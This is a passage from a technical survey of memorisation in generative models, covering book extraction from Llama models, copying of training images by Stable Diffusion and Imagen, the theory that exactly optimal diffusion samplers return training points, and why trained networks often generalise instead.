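| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorise more, and Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more than Llama 3.1 8B. But size can't explain the difference between the two Llama models in the table, which have nearly the same number of parameters. The pattern also doesn't always hold for individual books, and *Sandman Slim* is an exception. Cooper and colleagues expected popular books to be memorised more because pieces of them also appear elsewhere. They chose half of the 200 books deliberately, so the results don't describe Books3 as a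 whole.

Commercial models can also reproduce long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4% and 96% of the same *Harry Potter* book from four models available in 2025, but most of their tests on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

### Memorised and new text in language diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right. A language diffusion model instead starts with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and turns it into text over many steps. In training, it learns to restore real text after some of the tokens have been replaced with blanks or random ones. A model that did this optimally on the training set would again reproduce the training data, because if the visible part of a damaged text matches only one training document, the best prediction for the missing part is the rest of that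 document.

Elgorni and Lucibello tested this on CIFAR-10 images, treating each as a sequence of 3,072 tokens. After training on a small subset, their model could accurately reconstruct a training image when 95% of its tokens were hidden. Some images it generated from scratch were also nearly identical to training images, and the share of these copies fell as the training set grew.

Pham studied the change in more detail with 162 models that start from random tokens. The models had about 24, 135 or 384 million parameters and trained on between 0.01% and 100% of a standard collection of English sentences. Pham then replaced some of the tokens in 5,000 training sequences and 5,000 unseen ones, and measured how many of the original tokens each model restored.

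With very little training data, the models restored training sequences perfectly but failed on unseen ones, often changing even tokens that were still correct. As the training set grew, recovery fell for training sequences and rose for unseen ones until the two rates were equal. Larger models needed more data to reach this point. All the models trained for up to a million steps, so those with less data probably also saw each sequence more often. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less data from that of more repetition.

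*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) compares language diffusion models to associative memories, which are networks that restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. In the paper's account, memorisation and creativity coexist, because one model can restore both training and unseen text while also generating new sequences. This is clearest at intermediate training set sizes, where the model still recovers training sequences more often but has begun to recover unseen ones better. Once it recovers both at the same rate, recovery no longer shows any extra probability on the training data.

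A model can also combine memorised and new text within one sentence. Given a damaged training sentence, a model trained on the full dataset restored some of the original words and replaced others, forming a new sentence. Even models that no longer memorised whole sequences predicted some tokens with near certainty. Pham suggests that these are function words and common phrases, which have to stay fixed for the text to be fluent.

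A low recovery rate on unseen text doesn't necessarily mean failure, because a sentence often has several valid completions and the measure accepts only the original. A high rate on training text also doesn't show how often a model would produce that text from random tokens. Pham looked for indirect evidence on this by using GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to score freely generated text. The scores were good for models trained on very little data, worse for medium-sized datasets and good again for large ones, which fits a change from copying training sentences to writing plausible new ones.

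## Diffusion models, whose exact optimum returns the training data, from 2020

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing that noise step by step. If it minimised its training loss exactly, it would produce only images from its training data. Jonathan Ho and colleagues published an influential version in 2020, and by 2022 the best-known image generators used the method, including Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Midjourney. Google reported that overfitting was not a problem for Imagen, but in 2022 and 2023 researchers found that diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images.

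### Training images among the outputs

For *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion, using captions drawn at random from its training data. A copy-detection network found close matches in the training data for 1.88% of them. Some matches were partial, such as the same sofa and wall with a different painting. The true rate was probably higher, because the search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data.

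Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for generated images that were near-exact copies of training images. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. Different random noise normally leads to different images, so they treated at least 10 nearly identical images from the same caption as a sign of memorisation. They found 94 copied training images using a strict numerical test, and 109 when they added copies identified by eye. Most of these had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

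Imagen copied more often, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. It also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its data, while a similar search of 10,000 images found none that Stable Diffusion reproduced. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from the newer systems Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Systems whose developers had removed duplicates still reproduced templates, which are layouts that many training images share.

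These early studies relied on similarity thresholds with no known error rate. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, instead compared ordinary training images with 61 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 was known to reproduce. They generated pictures from the captions of both groups and measured how closely each picture resembled the image its caption came from. They confirmed copying for 36 of the 61 images, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%. Most of the copying involved layout, and only 39 of 1,826 generated pictures (2.1%) matched a training image pixel by pixel.

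Majhi and Bagchi also trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and generated 500 images from each. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

| Training images | Copies among 500 outputs | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
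| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Training three times longer on 1,000 images raised the number of copies from 2 to 24. A sample of 500 can also miss rare copies. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 larger models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Among about a million outputs, they found 1,280 different training images, or roughly one for every 800 outputs.

### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, we pick a training image xᵢ, draw a vector ε of d independent standard normal numbers, and form the noisy image

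x = xᵢ + σε.

The noise level σ ranges from almost zero, where the image hardly changes, to a value σ_max so large that almost nothing of the image remains. A network receives x and σ and estimates the noise. If ε̂ is its estimate, training minimises

(1/n) Σ E |ε̂(xᵢ + σε, σ) − ε|²,

averaged over noise levels, where E is the average over random draws of ε.

A network that estimates the noise also provides the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images. If we know that x came from xᵢ, its density is a normal curve around xᵢ, with score −(x − xᵢ)/σ² = −ε/σ. Usually several clean images could have produced the same x. The score of the noisy images as a whole is then the average of −ε/σ over these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. An average is also the estimate with the smallest squared error, so a perfectly trained network gives

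s(x, σ) = −ε̂(x, σ)/σ.

Baptista and colleagues show that, with matching weights on the noise levels, the denoising loss differs from the squared error of the score only by a constant. Minimising the denoising loss therefore also minimises the score error, without requiring knowledge of the density.

To generate an image, we draw x from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_max and lower σ to zero while x follows the reverse equation

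dx/dσ = −σ s(x, σ).

When σ falls by a small amount Δ, x moves by σ s(x, σ) Δ, toward higher density. Let p be the density of the noisy images at level σ. Adding noise spreads probability the way heat spreads, so ∂p/∂σ = σ∇²p. Since ∇p = p s, the right-hand side equals ∇·(σ p s), which is the rate at which the density would change if every point moved with velocity −σs as σ rose. Running this motion backward therefore undoes the spreading, and with the true score it turns noise into new draws from the true distribution.

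Another common sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, but its samples have the same distribution at each noise level. Many models shrink the image while adding noise, which rescales the formulas but doesn't change the argument.

### The exact optimum on a finite sample

The network trains on only n images. Adding noise to them gives the density

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ N(x; xᵢ, σ²),

a mixture of n normal curves, each centred on a training point. For a given noisy input x, the probability that it came from xᵢ is

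wᵢ(x, σ) = exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − xⱼ|²/(2σ²)).

The weights add up to 1. Averaging −(x − xᵢ)/σ² with these weights gives the empirical score,

s(x, σ) = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ − x)/σ².

It points from x toward a weighted average of the training points. Baptista and colleagues prove that it minimises the training loss over all functions, for any positive weighting of the noise levels.

The mixture p̂ is also a kernel density estimate with normal bumps and bandwidth h = σ. Merger and Goldt (2026) derive the same correspondence in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*. An exactly optimal diffusion model therefore contains the kernel estimates for all bandwidths, and sampling moves from the widest to the narrowest.

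For the five waiting times, the empirical score at 5.37 minutes depends on the following weights.

| Noise level σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 8 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 4.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The sampler keeps shrinking the bandwidth past the value a statistician would choose to suit the sample. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the kernel estimate becomes the empirical distribution.

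### Why the reverse equation ends at a training point

For any two training points, the ratio of their weights is

wⱼ/wᵢ = exp(−(|x − xⱼ|² − |x − xᵢ|²)/(2σ²)).

If x is closer to xᵢ, this ratio goes to zero as σ shrinks. One weight then tends to 1, and the reverse equation becomes approximately

dx/dσ = (x − xᵢ)/σ.

Its solution is x − xᵢ = Cσ for some constant C, so halving the noise level halves the distance to the training point.

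With images, one weight can far exceed the others while σ is still large, because squared differences add up over all the pixel values. Suppose two images have 3,072 values each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and typically differ by 0.2 at each value. If we add noise with σ = 1 to one of them, that image's weight is typically more than 10²⁶ times the other's, even though the noise at each value is typically five times the difference between the images.

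This doesn't yet prove that sampling copies training points, because x moves while σ falls, and its nearest training point may change along the way. Baptista and colleagues address this by dividing space into cells, one for each training point, containing the locations closer to it than to any other. They assume the training points are distinct, and call a location a limit point if the path keeps coming arbitrarily close to it as σ goes to zero. They prove that, from any start, every limit point is a training point or lies on a boundary between cells. If a path has a limit point inside a cell, it converges to that cell's training point, and its distance from that point is at most a constant times σ.

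The weighted average always lies among the training points, so the path is always pulled toward a bounded region. Baptista and colleagues then shrink each cell slightly, leaving a margin along its boundary. Inside a shrunken cell, every weight except that of the cell's own training point vanishes as σ falls. Once σ is small enough, the motion at the edge of the shrunken cell points inward, so a path inside cannot leave and must approach that training point.

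Baptista and colleagues conjecture that a path starting from a normally distributed random point has zero probability of ending on a boundary. In simulations with 20 training points in the plane, 30 paths from random starts converged to training points at the predicted rate.

A property of the reverse equation suggests a short proof of the conjecture. In *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that if the starting point is drawn from the training data noised to level σ_max, the final distribution is exactly the empirical distribution. The empirical distribution gives the boundaries zero probability, so the starting points that lead to a boundary must have zero probability under the noised data distribution. Because that distribution's density is positive everywhere, these points occupy no volume,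 so a normal distribution also gives them zero probability.

### Two training points

Suppose the training points are −1 and 1. The weighted average is then tanh(x/σ²), and the reverse equation is

dx/dσ = (x − tanh(x/σ²))/σ.

The table follows a path that is at x = 0.3 when σ = 0.5.

| Noise level σ | Position x | Weight on −1 | Weighted average | Distance to 1, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
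| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.083 | 0.834 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.428 | 0.005 | 0.991 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.570 | 0.000003 | 1.000 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.714 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.000 | 1.43 |

By σ = 0.4, the point at −1 has almost no influence. From then on the path closely follows x = 1 − 1.43σ, which gives x = 0.986 at σ = 0.01 and approaches 1 as σ goes to 0.

In one dimension, we can find where a path ends more simply. Paths can't cross, so the share of probability to the left of a path never changes. At σ = 0.5, about 53.8% of the noised distribution lies to the left of 0.3. At σ = 0, half the probability is at −1 and half at 1, so a path with 53.8% to its left must end at 1. Any other path that starts above zero also has more than half the probability to its left and ends at 1, while any path that starts below zero ends at −1. A path that starts at exactly zero stays there.

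### Stopping before the noise level reaches zero

The empirical score grows without limit at most locations as σ goes to zero, so in practice samplers often stop at a small positive noise level. Each output then contains some noise but still depends on a single training point. If the sampler stops at σ = 0.2 in the two-point example, its outputs form two bumps of width 0.2 around −1 and 1. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, prove the general result that a model using the empirical score with early stopping has an output distribution as close as one likes to a kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ, provided that sampling starts from enough noise and stops late enough. Without early stopping, the output distribution is the empirical distribution. With the empirical score for CIFAR-10, they obtained the original pictures with a little noise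 added.

The usual guarantees for diffusion models can't rule out memorisation, because they concern only the distribution of the outputs. These theorems show that if the learned score has a small average squared error, the outputs have nearly the same distribution as true data with a little noise added. Li and colleagues prove that the empirical score meets this condition when the sample is large enough. For normally distributed data, a sample size of order d/σ^(d+4) is sufficient if the allowed error and the probability of success are fixed. A model that uses the empirical score then has nearly the right output distribution, yet every output is a training point plus noise.

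Li and colleagues conclude that the model produces only replicas, which is too strong if "replica" means a copy in the sense of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Suppose the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is 0.05, and an output counts as a copy only if it falls in a ball where the model's probability is at least 20 times the true probability. If these balls don't overlap, at most about 5% of the outputs can be copies. An accurate output distribution therefore limits copying by this definition, even though each output starts from one training point.

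No image dataset could be as large as the theorem requires. With 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.14, the expression 1/σ^(d+4) exceeds 10²⁶⁰⁰. The noisy CIFAR-10 pictures therefore show copying by a model whose score fits the training data perfectly but isn't known to be close to the true score. A low training loss doesn't show that it is close, because the empirical score has the lowest possible loss whether or not it is accurate.

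### Signs of the same behaviour in trained networks

Trained networks don't usually reach the exact optimum, and Baptista and colleagues also tested penalties and small networks that can keep a model away from it. Some training images still attract a trained network's outputs. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to an image and let Stable Diffusion v1.4 remove it without a prompt. One run of 10,000 cycles settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then moved to a scene with a white couch. Reverse image searches found near-duplicates of both scenes on shopping sites, and earlier work had traced them to duplicated training images.

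This only partly matches the theory, because the layout of the room stayed fixed while details such as the pictures on the wall kept changing. At the exact optimum, the details would also become fixed as the noise level went to zero.

Pham found another departure from the optimum in models trained on four image datasets. Some generated images recurred but matched no training image. They were most common at intermediate training set sizes, where the models were shifting from copying to generating new images. The empirical score can't explain them, because its paths end at training points, except from a set of starting points with probability zero.

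A single model can also copy some training images while generating new images in other regions of the data. Merger and Goldt trained models on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size and measured how far each training image was from its ten nearest neighbours. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was much closer than the second nearest, for example less than a tenth as far away. The models copied isolated training images more often than images in crowded regions, and as the training set grew, copying disappeared first in the crowded regions. The models also copied more from classes with more varied images.

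Merger and Goldt explain this with the kernel estimate, whose bumps overlap where training points are dense but stay separate around isolated ones.

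## How much data kernel smoothing needs in high dimension, from 2024

A diffusion sampler that follows the empirical score copies training examples because it keeps narrowing the bandwidth. For images, stopping at the bandwidth a statistician would choose doesn't help. A bandwidth wide enough to merge neighbouring training images adds so much noise that it obscures the picture, and a narrower one would need far more data to merge them than any real dataset contains.

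The classical convergence rates keep the dimension d fixed while the number of samples n grows, so they are a poor guide for a dataset like CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Biroli and Mézard let n and d grow together with a = (log n)/d fixed. If a = 0.1, for example, n is 164 at d = 51 and about 27,000 at d = 102. For CIFAR-10, a is only 0.0035.

### From many neighbours to a few

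In one of their examples, each of 51 coordinates is standard normal. We have 164 training points and use normal bumps of width h to estimate the density at a new point x drawn from the same distribution.

If h is above about 1.61, many training points contribute to the estimate, and its variation across samples follows a normal distribution, as in low dimensions. Below 1.61, most of the variation comes from rare samples in which a training point lies unusually close to x and its bump adds more than all the others together. Below about 1.37, the few training points nearest x make up almost the whole estimate in a typical sample.

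The lower threshold can be explained by the distances between points. The squared distance from x to a training point is typically about 102, or 2 per coordinate. A bump's height falls off as exp(−(squared distance)/(2h²)), so at h = 1.37 a point at squared distance 55 contributes about 270,000 times as much as one at 102. Only about one point in 164 is that close, but such points supply most of the estimate's average over all possible samples. At smaller h, the average depends on even closer points, and a sample of 164 usually contains none. The estimate then comes from the nearest points the sample does contain.

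For standard normal data, the lower threshold solves

½ log(1 + 1/h²) − h²/(2(1 + h²)²) = a.

The left side shrinks as h grows, so a larger a gives a lower threshold. Doubling a to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.61 and 1.37 to about 1.23 and 1.05. (An early passage in the paper describes a threshold as increasing with a, but the later formulas show that both fall.) More data therefore allows narrower bumps, but a grows only with the logarithm of n.

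Physicists call this kind of change a glass transition. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) finds the same transition in diffusion sampling with the empirical score, where it marks the start of memorisation.

### Why the best bandwidth still depends on the nearest points

Let D be the distance from x to the nearest training point. When that point dominates, the log of the estimate is approximately

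−log n − (d/2) log(2πh²) − D²/(2h²).

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = D/√d. In the example D² is about 55, so the best h by Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 1.04, well below 1.37. Noise of width h moves a point by about h√d, so at this bandwidth it moves the nearest training point by about that point's distance from x.

A wider bandwidth does worse because of blurring. Above h = 1.37, the estimate closely follows the true density blurred by h, so the divergence falls as h shrinks. It is still falling at 1.37 and rises only when the bumps become too narrow to reach new points. The table below uses an approximation for large d, so the figures are rough at d = 51.

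| Bandwidth h | Divergence from the truth with n = 164 | Sample size at which h would be the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 5 |
| 1.61 | 14 | 25 |
| 1.37 | 10 | 164 |
| 1.04 | 7 | 31,000 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 7 billion |
| 0.5 | 54 | 10¹⁶ |

Even the best bandwidth gives a poor estimate. A divergence of 7 means the true density at a new point is typically about 1,100 times the estimated one. Fitting a separate normal curve to each coordinate would reduce the divergence to about 0.3, but only because the coordinates in this example are independent and normal.

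Biroli and Mézard also show that squared error is misleading here. It depends on the integral of the squared density, which in high dimension comes mostly from regions where data rarely fall. In the example, most of the integral comes from points whose squared distance from the centre is about 25, while a typical draw has a squared distance of 51 and only about one draw in a thousand is as close as 25. The bandwidth with the smallest expected squared error is about 1.2, but its error is less than two parts in a million lower than that of an estimate of zero everywhere.

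If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were independent and normal, the lower threshold for 50,000 images would be about 3.7 times the standard deviation of a pixel value. Any bandwidth h small enough to leave a picture recognisable would be far below that, so no choice of h would make a kernel model work well on such data.

### Which regions a model copies

The calculation for normal data applies to a typical new point, but real datasets have crowded and empty regions. Merger and Goldt derived a criterion for a particular location, replacing the normal bump with a ball of radius h. This is reasonable in high dimension because normal noise nearly always moves a point by about the same distance, and most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

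Let p be the probability that the true distribution gives to the ball around x, and m the number of training points in that ball. The kernel estimate at x is m/n divided by the ball's volume. On average m is np, and the probability that the ball is empty is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np).

Let n = exp(ad) and p = exp(−bd), so that np = exp((a − b)d). If b < a, np goes to infinity as d grows, the percentage difference between m and np goes to zero, and the estimate approaches the average true density over the ball. If b > a, np goes to zero, so the ball is almost certainly empty and the estimate is zero. The boundary is at p = 1/n, up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially in d.

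With 164 training points, a ball holding a tenth of the probability contains about 16 of them, while a ball holding a thousandth is empty in 85% of samples. Doubling d with a and b fixed raises n to about 27,000 and lowers the two probabilities to a hundredth and a millionth. The first ball then contains about 270 points, and the second is empty in 97% of samples.

Empty balls matter for copying because the probability that the kernel estimate puts in a sparse region can only go in isolated balls around single training points.

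Merger and Goldt's experiments with trained networks fit this account. The CIFAR-10 models copied isolated images more often than images in crowded regions. This could have been an artefact of how copying was measured, which was by comparing an output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. An output near an isolated image is far from any other training image, so it could look like a copy even if it wasn't one. Merger and Goldt repeated the measurement with held-out photographs in place of the generated images, and the ratio of the two distances hardly changed with isolation. The results were also similar whether they measured isolation with 5, 10, 20 or 50 neighbours.

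The models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, also produced copies and new images, and they copied isolated portraits more often. Merger and Goldt had reduced the portraits to greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels.

Copying also fell as the training set grew, but part of that fall may be due to less repetition. Every model trained for a million steps on batches of 100 images, so training used each portrait about 25,000 times when there were 4,000 of them and about 5,000 times when there were 20,000. This difference in repetition can't explain the differences between crowded and isolated images within one model.

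For data with several classes, the probability near x is a sum over classes. In high dimension, the class with the largest share near x dominates that sum, so the criterion predicts more copying from classes whose members are spread out. Merger and Goldt found this in three comparisons:

| Training data | Copied less | Copied more |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplanes and ships | Trucks and automobiles |
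| CelebA | Portraits without hats | Portraits with hats |
| Equal mixture of CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |

Airplanes and ships are probably closer together because many of their pictures have a blue background. This is a weakness of the measure, since distance between pixel values can reflect the background more than the object. A network may in effect use some other distance, and Merger and Goldt suggest this could help explain why memorisation depends on the size of the model.

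The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, but they don't test the boundary itself, because nobody estimated p. The theory also predicts a sudden change at the boundary, whereas copying in the trained models rose gradually with isolation. Merger and Goldt suspect that the rise was gradual because the number of dimensions was finite.

### Images may have far fewer dimensions than pixels

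The most common objection to these calculations is that d is the wrong dimension to use. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real images may lie near a surface of much lower dimension k. Moving along this surface would change the lighting, the viewpoint or the shape of an object. The number of training points within a small distance h of a point on the surface is then of order nhᵏ, which can be large even when nhᵈ is close to zero.

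The ordinary kernel formula needs a correction in this case because a surface has no volume in the full space, so the true distribution has no density there. Kendrick (2025), in *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets*, points out that the usual estimate is therefore not meaningful and proves that a modified version converges to the density on the surface. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) similarly obtains convergence rates that depend on k by dividing by hᵏ instead of hᵈ.

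Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from distances between images. If data are spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within radius r grows like rᵏ. Suppose an image's 20th-nearest neighbour is 3% farther away than its 10th. The number of neighbours has doubled, so 1.03ᵏ = 2 and k is about 23. Their method averages many such comparisons, and gave these results with between 3 and 20 neighbours:

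| Dataset | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 to 13 |
| CelebA | 9 to 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 |

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so even the highest estimate is a tiny fraction of d. As a check, Pope and colleagues generated dog pictures with an adversarial network while varying only 10 of its 128 random inputs, and the estimates were near 10. They also trained classifiers on generated pictures. The classifiers needed more training examples when the data had a higher intrinsic dimension, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made almost no difference to how many they needed.

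The estimate for CIFAR-10 doubles when the number of neighbours rises from 3 to 20, and the method assumes that the density is nearly constant around each image, which may be false. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the surface hypothesis is controversial. Their learning experiments test classification, not image generation. A low k makes new images easier to generate only if it is low enough for the available n.

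### Whether low dimension is enough

Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, calculated when a sampler that follows the empirical score begins to copy. For normal data on a flat k-dimensional surface, with variance v in each direction along it, a typical path becomes trapped by one training point at the noise level

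σ² = v/(n^(2/k) − 1).

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) gives a more general rule that explains this formula. Picking out one of n training images takes log n units of information, so copying starts when a noisy image carries more than that about the clean image it came from. For normally distributed data on the surface, a noisy image carries (k/2) log(1 + v/σ²) units, and setting this equal to log n gives the formula above.

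We can use it for a rough calculation about CIFAR-10. The total variance over all pixels is fixed, so v is larger when fewer directions share it. If s is the standard deviation of a pixel value, then v = s²d/k. With d = 3,072, the results are as follows.

| Assumed dimension k | Noise level at which copying starts with 50,000 images | Images needed to lower that level to 0.1s |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 11.9s | 10³⁰⁷⁹ |
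| 26 | 9.5s | 10⁵³ |
| 13 | 7.4s | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Low dimension greatly reduces the required data, but the amount is still more than anyone could collect. In every row, one training image dominates while the noise is still more than seven times stronger than the picture. Real images don't lie on a flat surface with equal variance in every direction, so the exact figures would differ. Achilli and colleagues find the same exponential dependence on k for the curved surfaces they studied.

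They are nevertheless more optimistic, because they allow the sampler to stop early. As with Biroli and Mézard, the noise level that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is below the level at which copying starts. As k/d shrinks, this optimal level goes to zero faster than the copying level, so the sampler can stop at very little noise and still fit well by this measure. But each output is still a training point plus a little noise, as with any early stop under the empirical score.

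Experiments also suggest that low dimension does not fully explain generalisation. Hunt and colleagues cite several studies in which models that used the empirical score failed to generalise on data of realistic dimension. Networks trained on datasets of the same size do generate new images, so something else must prevent them from matching the empirical score.

A network may learn the surface the data lie on before it learns how probability is distributed along it. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) note in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* that, with n samples, the error in estimating a distribution on a k-dimensional surface falls only like n^(−1/k). At k = 26, halving the error takes 67 million times as much data. They prove that a rough estimate of the score can capture the surface with an error that falls at a rate close to 1/n. The resulting model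 produces new points on the surface, but with the wrong frequencies.

*Losing dimensions* (2024) reports that as data become scarce, a diffusion model gradually loses independent directions in which its outputs can vary, before it starts making exact copies. At this stage of memorisation, an image could be new in some respects and fixed in others.

Hunt and colleagues study a different way to reduce the information available, in which a model restores each pixel using only the patch of the noisy image around it. The model compares this patch with the same part of every training image and averages the pixel's values in the likely matches. Different pixels can match different training images, so the result can be a new combination of them even though every comparison uses the training set.

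At high noise, a patch L pixels wide carries information roughly proportional to L²/σ². Setting this equal to log n gives a critical width proportional to σ√(log n), so the patch has to shrink as the sampler removes noise. In one test at σ = 1, patches 7 pixels wide worked best. Patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but failed on a new one, while patches 5 pixels wide did poorly on both.

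A patch must also be wide enough to include the neighbouring pixels that help remove the noise. In photographs, the useful width grows with σ at almost the same rate as the critical width, because photographs have similar statistics at different scales. Hunt and colleagues conclude that log n needs to grow only like the image width raised to a small power, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If 50,000 images were enough at one size and the power were 0.2, doubling the width would require about 250,000 images. If log n had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, the same doubling would require about 6 × 10¹⁸.

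This calculation covers the data needed to remove noise reasonably well without copying. Meeting that requirement doesn't guarantee convincing pictures, because small patches can't ensure that distant parts of an image fit together. The theory also leaves out any other effects of a network's architecture and training.

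## Why trained networks often stop short of copying, from 2023

A network that exactly minimised the diffusion training loss would reproduce its training images, yet networks trained on large datasets mostly generate new ones. They must fall short of the minimum, perhaps because they have too few parameters to represent the optimal function, because training ends before they reach it, or because they learn other functions more easily.

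Marion and Wu survey this work in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026). They say generalisation requires both novelty, meaning no copies of the training data, and fidelity, meaning outputs that follow the true distribution.

### Too few parameters to copy

At low noise, the empirical score changes abruptly between training points. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, the weighted average at σ = 0.1 jumps from almost −1 to almost 1 as x goes from −0.03 to 0.03. A larger training set has many more such jumps, and a small network can't reproduce them all.

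Baptista and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 20 points in the plane. After 200,000 passes through the data, the samples lay closer to the training points with 5,068 parameters than with 508, and closer still with 69,388. In a separate test, they fixed the width at 256 units per layer and varied the training from 5,000 to 300,000 passes. The share of samples within 0.1 of a training point rose with longer training. (On average, a training point's nearest neighbour was 0.43 away.)

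Whether the network output the noise or the score also mattered. A noise estimate is divided by σ to get the score, so the score can grow without limit as σ goes to zero, even if the network's output stays moderate. When Baptista and colleagues trained networks to output the score directly, fewer samples landed near training points, at every width and training time they compared.

The image experiment used only two training images, each 64 × 64 pixels with a white square in one corner. The network was a U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions and is the usual choice for image diffusion. After 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 passes, some of the generated images were clean and new. After 50,000, all 16 images in the test matched one of the two originals. Networks with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters all ended up copying perfectly, since even the smallest had enough capacity for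 two images, but the larger ones did so sooner. Two images don't define a distribution, so this experiment can't show whether the new images were good.

With more data, a network's capacity can limit copying. Pham trained U-Nets of three widths on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches, and the wider networks kept copying up to larger training set sizes. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) discuss a simplified network with a random, fixed first layer, where training adjusts only the second. Earlier work had shown that this network can no longer memorise its data once n exceeds the number of hidden units. When the two are equal, the second layer has as many weights as the training set has numbers.

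Many real networks are far above this limit. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a U-Net with about 500 million parameters on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, which contain about 50 million numbers. With ten parameters per number, the network could easily have copied the images, and it did begin to copy them late in training. But when they stopped training just before copying began, the network generated good images and no copies, which a shortage of parameters can't explain.

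### Good images first, copies later

Bonnaire and colleagues followed this change while training a U-Net with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity portraits, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality by the Fréchet Inception distance. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

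Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps (parameter updates, each usually based on a small batch of images), whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image. A model with 1,024 portraits would start copying at about 300,000 steps, and one with 8,192 at about 2.5 million. Below about 330 portraits, copying begins before the images reach their best quality, so no stopping time gives images that are both good and new.

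The training and test losses were almost identical at first, so the learned score hardly depended on which portraits were in the training set. Then the test loss rose while the training loss kept falling. Copies appeared some time after the losses separated, because the network had to fit the empirical score quite closely before it reproduced whole portraits.

Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 images. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. They also found it in Stable Diffusion after further training on a small set of captioned pictures, and in a language diffusion model with 165 million parameters trained on up to 1,024 passages of 256 characters.

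In another test, Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and generated images from the same noise throughout training. The two models produced nearly identical faces before copying began, then each drifted toward its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had compared finished models and found such agreement only with large training sets. In the newer test, models trained on small sets also agreed for part of training, although the faces they generated then were not fully coherent.

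### Why the delay grows with the sample

Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model of training, kernel regression, in which the learned function is a sum of components that training fits independently. The error in each component shrinks exponentially,

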